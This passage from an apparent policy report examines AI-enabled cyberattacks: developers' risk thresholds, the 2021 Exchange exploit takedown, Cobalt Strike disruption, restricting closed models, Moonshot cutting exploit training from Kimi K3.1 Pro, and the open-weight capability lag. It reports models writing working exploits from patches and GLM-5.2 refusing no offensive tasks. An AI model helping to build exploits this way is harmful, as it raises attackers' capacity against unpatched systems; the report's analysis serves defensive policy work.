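| OpenAI, High | Removes limits on scaling attacks, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| OpenAI, Critical | Produces working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Not named | Not named | Yes |
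| Anthropic | Significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | Only for sophisticated attacks | Yes, by implication | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | If the added harm is severe | If the added harm is severe | Not named |

OpenAI's thresholds cover beginners indirectly, because a model that needs only a goal can work for anyone with access to it. They could miss a model that helps many beginners through one difficult stage but can't automate the rest. Anthropic's wording covers help short of automation, but a model could greatly increase the number of simple attacks without crossing the threshold.

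Google DeepMind's threshold is closest to the risk model because it refers to expected harm, so many small attacks could meet it if their combined damage were severe enough. Applying it would require estimating how many people attack and how often, which are among the least certain numbers in Murray and colleagues' work. The Forum leaves open how to weigh uplift spread across many novices against uplift that lets one actor carry out a very large attack.

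Few of the thresholds contain numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Amazon's framework for using the phrase "material uplift" without defining how much uplift is material.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, its highest threshold. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 3 September it presented GPT-6 Astra as the first model at the Critical level, according to Mathrubhumi, an Indian news outlet. The Zero Energy results fit these ratings, since Sol failed every attempt and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The range also resembles part of the Critical definition, because the models received only a goal and the target was hardened, but it lacked the defenders a critical system should have.

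The Forum notes that the frameworks generally do not address highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, even though these attackers may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's framework is an exception because its highest threshold covers both a low-skilled actor who becomes able to find and exploit major flaws and an expert group that gains new ways to attack hardened targets.

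## Whether withholding or removing tools limits their spread

A tool adds to expected damage for as long as attackers can get it and it still works on some targets. Code-hosting sites, vendors and police have tried to shorten that time by taking down attack tools, and AI developers restrict their models for similar reasons. Restriction has worked best where attackers still depend on something that others control, such as a server or an account, and has done little against code that anyone can copy.

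### The dispute over publishing attack code

Security researchers have argued for decades about whether to publish exploits. The argument arose again in March 2021 over exploit code for Microsoft Exchange, email software that many organisations run on their own servers. A Chinese state-sponsored group had been exploiting flaws in Exchange since January, and Microsoft released emergency patches in early March. About a week later Nguyen Jang, a researcher in Vietnam, worked backwards from the patches and published exploit code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours. Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that attackers had infected as many as 100,000 servers in the preceding weeks, and that about 125,000 still lacked the patch.

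Many researchers objected that defenders need exploit code to test systems and understand attacks. Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, pointed out that professionals use Metasploit too. He regretted that nobody could share tools with professionals without also sharing them with attackers, but wrote that "many people (like me) believe the benefits outweigh the risks". CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate* reports that Matt Graeber of the security company Red Canary disagreed and urged researchers to keep exploits to themselves and publish the defensive measures they learn from them. Those measures would help system owners block an attack, but owners would still need a way to test whether the defence works.

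Nguyen said his code would prompt organisations to patch. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, agreed that working code can give them the incentive they need. Other analysts replied that some small organisations lack the resources to patch quickly, however strong the incentive. Kenna's finding that early exploit code did not speed up fixes is only weak evidence against Nguyen's argument, because it concerned code released before the patch, whereas Nguyen released his afterwards.

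Supporters of publication also argue that secrecy leaves attackers with a private advantage. By the time GitHub removed the exploit code, at least ten advanced hacking groups had used the Exchange flaws. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers broke into servers en masse. But publishing the code could also help other attackers. Dave Kennedy, founder of the security firm TrustedSec, objected to the removal because Microsoft had already patched the flaws. The researcher Marcus Hutchins replied that more than 50,000 servers were still unpatched and called the release of a ready-made exploit "recklessness and stupid".

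Both sides had a point, because they were worried about different attackers. Publishing the code gave little help to groups that already had an exploit and more to people who couldn't write one. But Nguyen's code needed a few changes before it would work in a real attack, so a low-skill actor would have had to wait for someone else to make them.

### What removal from GitHub achieved

The code was on GitHub for about six hours, according to The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021). Copies stayed available elsewhere, and GitHub later allowed people to upload it again. The removal may have delayed some attackers by a few hours or days, but there is no estimate of how many attacks it prevented.

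GitHub said it had removed the code because attackers were exploiting the flaws. Critics suspected it of protecting its parent company's product. Hutchins doubted this because he had seen GitHub remove code aimed at other companies' software.

After a month of public comment, GitHub changed its rules. Its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) explicitly permits "dual-use" code, which serves both research and attack, and lets users appeal against restrictions. Under the current policy, *Active Malware or Exploits*, GitHub can restrict such code in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an ongoing attack is using the site to deliver it. It usually does this by requiring people to log in, and deletes the code only as a last resort. The policy says these restrictions are not meant to remove every copy for good, so GitHub aims to disrupt a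 particular attack and accepts that the tool will stay in circulation.

Banning exploit authors has not worked much better. In April 2026 an anonymous researcher called Nightmare-Eclipse, protesting their treatment by Microsoft, began publishing exploits for unpatched Windows flaws. GitHub closed the account around 23 May. The researcher moved to GitLab, which suspended them on 26 May, according to Cyber Security News' *GitLab Suspends Windows Exploit Researcher Nightmare-Eclipse After GitHub Ban* (2026). By then the researcher had republished on GitLab the six tools that GitHub had hosted. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* reports that the researcher had disclosed a tenth flaw by mid-August, and Arghire's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'* (2026) reports another exploit in November. Notebookcheck observes that a personal blog with direct downloads can replace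 both sites.

Artex also kept spreading after its developer took down the original code. In each case, other people already had what they needed to run the tool, so its host or author could no longer stop them.

### How patching ages an exploit

Patches limit an exploit's usefulness more reliably than takedowns do. An exploit stops working on a machine once the owner installs the patch, but it still works on unpatched machines. Patching also doesn't remove an intruder who has already got in.

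How quickly a module loses its value therefore depends on how quickly owners patch. In Kenna's data, organisations took about 22 days to fix half of their Google and Microsoft flaws, and about 900 days for Linux and SAP. If owners kept patching at a steady rate, the share of machines still vulnerable after t days would be

share still vulnerable = 0.5^(t ÷ h)

where h is the time they take to fix half.

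| Time since the patch | Half fixed in 22 days | Half fixed in 900 days |
|---|---|---|
| 22 days | 50% | 98% |
| 90 days | 6% | 93% |
| 6.5 months | 0.2% | 86% |

If researchers withhold a module for 90 days after the patch, they avoid about 94% of the harm it could have done for the fast-patched software, but only 7% for the slow-patched software. These figures assume that harm is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines and how long they stay vulnerable. Withholding code for a few months therefore prevents little harm unless owners patch during that time.

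Real patching is less steady. Some owners never install a patch, so the last few percent of machines can stay vulnerable for years. Kenna's customers were paying for help with patching, so they were probably faster than most. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* reports that fixing outpaced exploitation in all 24 months of the study for Google and Microsoft software, but in only three months for Siemens and WordPress.

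### Illegal copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike doesn't become outdated in the same way, because most of its functions help an attacker who is already inside a network and don't rely on any single flaw. Criminals have used pirated copies since the mid-2010s. Paul Foster of Britain's National Crime Agency said these copies had "helped lower the barrier of entry into cybercrime" for people with little or no technical expertise.

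In April 2023 Microsoft, the software's owner Fortra and Health-ISAC, a body through which healthcare organisations share security information, announced legal and technical action against the copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes this as a change of approach, since Microsoft had previously disrupted the control servers of individual malware families. Its new aim was to remove illegal copies of a legitimate product. Two years later Fortra reported these results:

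- The number of unauthorised copies observed in the wild had fallen by 80%.
- The partners had seized more than 200 malicious domains.
- The average time between detecting an illegal copy and taking it down had fallen to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

Police joined the effort through Operation Morpheus, led by the National Crime Agency. In one week in June 2024, the operation targeted 690 instances of the software at 129 internet providers in 27 countries and took down 593 (86%).

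These efforts had two advantages that GitHub lacked. An attacker who uses Cobalt Strike needs a server on the internet to control the infected machines, and an internet provider can shut that server down even if the attacker keeps the software. Fortra also owns the product, so it could ask a court to act against unlicensed copies, which nobody can do for a free tool whose licence allows copying. This legal power has geographical limits, though, and a Fortra executive told Cybersecurity Dive that the seized domains were "generally under U.S. jurisdiction".

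The number of servers taken down overstates the damage to criminals, because these servers don't last long anyway. Censys' *2025 State of the Internet Report* found that half of Cobalt Strike's control servers disappeared within five days and three-quarters within 19. Many of the 593 would probably have disappeared within the month without any police action. But repeated takedowns may be one reason the servers are so short-lived. Servers for Viper, a less well-known tool, lasted a median of 18.5 days.

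Some attackers also seem to have switched tools. *2025 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report*, by Penny, Igoe and colleagues, found fewer Cobalt Strike servers in 2024 and notably more servers for Sliver and Brute Ratel, two similar products. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for about half of the offensive security tools it detected in 2025. Its share was falling while several rivals grew, but Recorded Future had also got better at detecting the rivals, which would lower Cobalt Strike's share even if nobody switched.

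The 80% fall is the best evidence that a sustained campaign can make a packaged tool scarcer. However, the figure comes from the company that sells the tool, and it measures copies rather than attacks. If attackers replaced most of the lost copies with something else, attacks may have fallen much less.

### Restricting access to AI models

The developer of a closed AI model has more control than Fortra, because users have to send every request to the developer's servers. The developer can choose who gets access, train the model to refuse some requests, monitor use and ban accounts.

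Limited releases such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing partly solve Ormandy's problem, since a developer can share a tool with professionals it has vetted without publishing it. But defenders who aren't chosen go without the tool. Raj makes this point in *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?*, which says that restricting a model like Large 4 could deny security researchers a valuable tool. The French company Mistral released Large 4 in October 2026 to help organisations find weaknesses in their own software. Small organisations may lose most from restrictions, because they are less likely to be chosen and already struggle to patch quickly.

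Refusals and bans apply only to one company's models, so a user whom Anthropic bans can turn to another developer. Artex's criminal users preferred cheap Chinese models, which could be a partial success for restriction if refusals pushed them towards weaker models. But many attackers might have chosen the cheap models for their price even if the expensive ones never refused. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cost of a long attempt on one of its simulated networks at about $85 with two of Anthropic's Claude Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

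Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, so the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model after release. Some developers also do little to restrict these models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

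### Removing attack material from training

Developers of open-weight models can still choose what a model learns before they release it. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it published in November 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities rose steadily during training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the later trial-and-error stage. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

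Moonshot then compared the resulting model with a version trained without the cuts. In the test, a model must write exploits for recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. It gets the source code, a short hint and three attempts at each task.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
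| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Writing an exploit is largely programming, so a model that is very good at programming can probably do much of it without special training.

Moonshot defended the release, arguing that open access helps defenders, such as those who check old code that rarely gets a security review. It also said that it didn't want open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, on Moonshot's own test, the cuts moved the model from above DeepSeek's to below it. This comparison is the one that matters for uplift, because attackers could already download DeepSeek's model. By that measure,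 the release added little to attackers' ability to write exploits. However, the test doesn't cover the rest of the attack chain, and Moonshot kept the general skills that a model needs to run existing tools inside a framework like Artex.

### The open-weight lag

Restricting a closed model is useful only until an open-weight model can do the same things. If a developer restricts access for R months and an open-weight model catches up after L months, the restriction delays attackers by at most

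delay = the smaller of R and L

With a lag of 6.5 months between closed and open models, restricting a closed model for three months delays attackers by three months, but restricting it for two years delays them by only 6.5 months. This assumes that attackers can't get the closed model in some other way and that they switch to the open one as soon as it appears.

Several organisations have estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026.

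| Source | Open-weight models | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Leading models | Cyber tests | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Separate cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber ability | 6–7 months |

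These figures don't show a clear trend, because the tests differ. The lag also depends on the task. In British and American government tests on a simulated company network, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, TechInformed reports. The testers still judged it able to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once someone had given it a target and initial access, an ability that restricting closed models cannot remove.

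Restriction might also lengthen the lag of six or seven months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation from stronger models may explain why Kimi K3 did so badly on the hardest exploits. If closed models refuse to write exploits, a model trained on their answers has fewer examples to learn from. This is only a possible explanation, but it gives developers a reason not to treat the lag as fixed.

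AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. At the patching rates above, 6.5 months is long enough to fix nearly all known flaws in fast-patched software, but 86% of machines running slow-patched software would still be vulnerable.

Defenders may have less time than this, because each fix they publish can show attackers where the flaw was. Nguyen needed about a week to turn Microsoft's patches into an exploit in 2021. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done the same with security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It produced working exploits for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers therefore don't need access to a restricted model to exploit a flaw it found, if they work from the fix before users install it.
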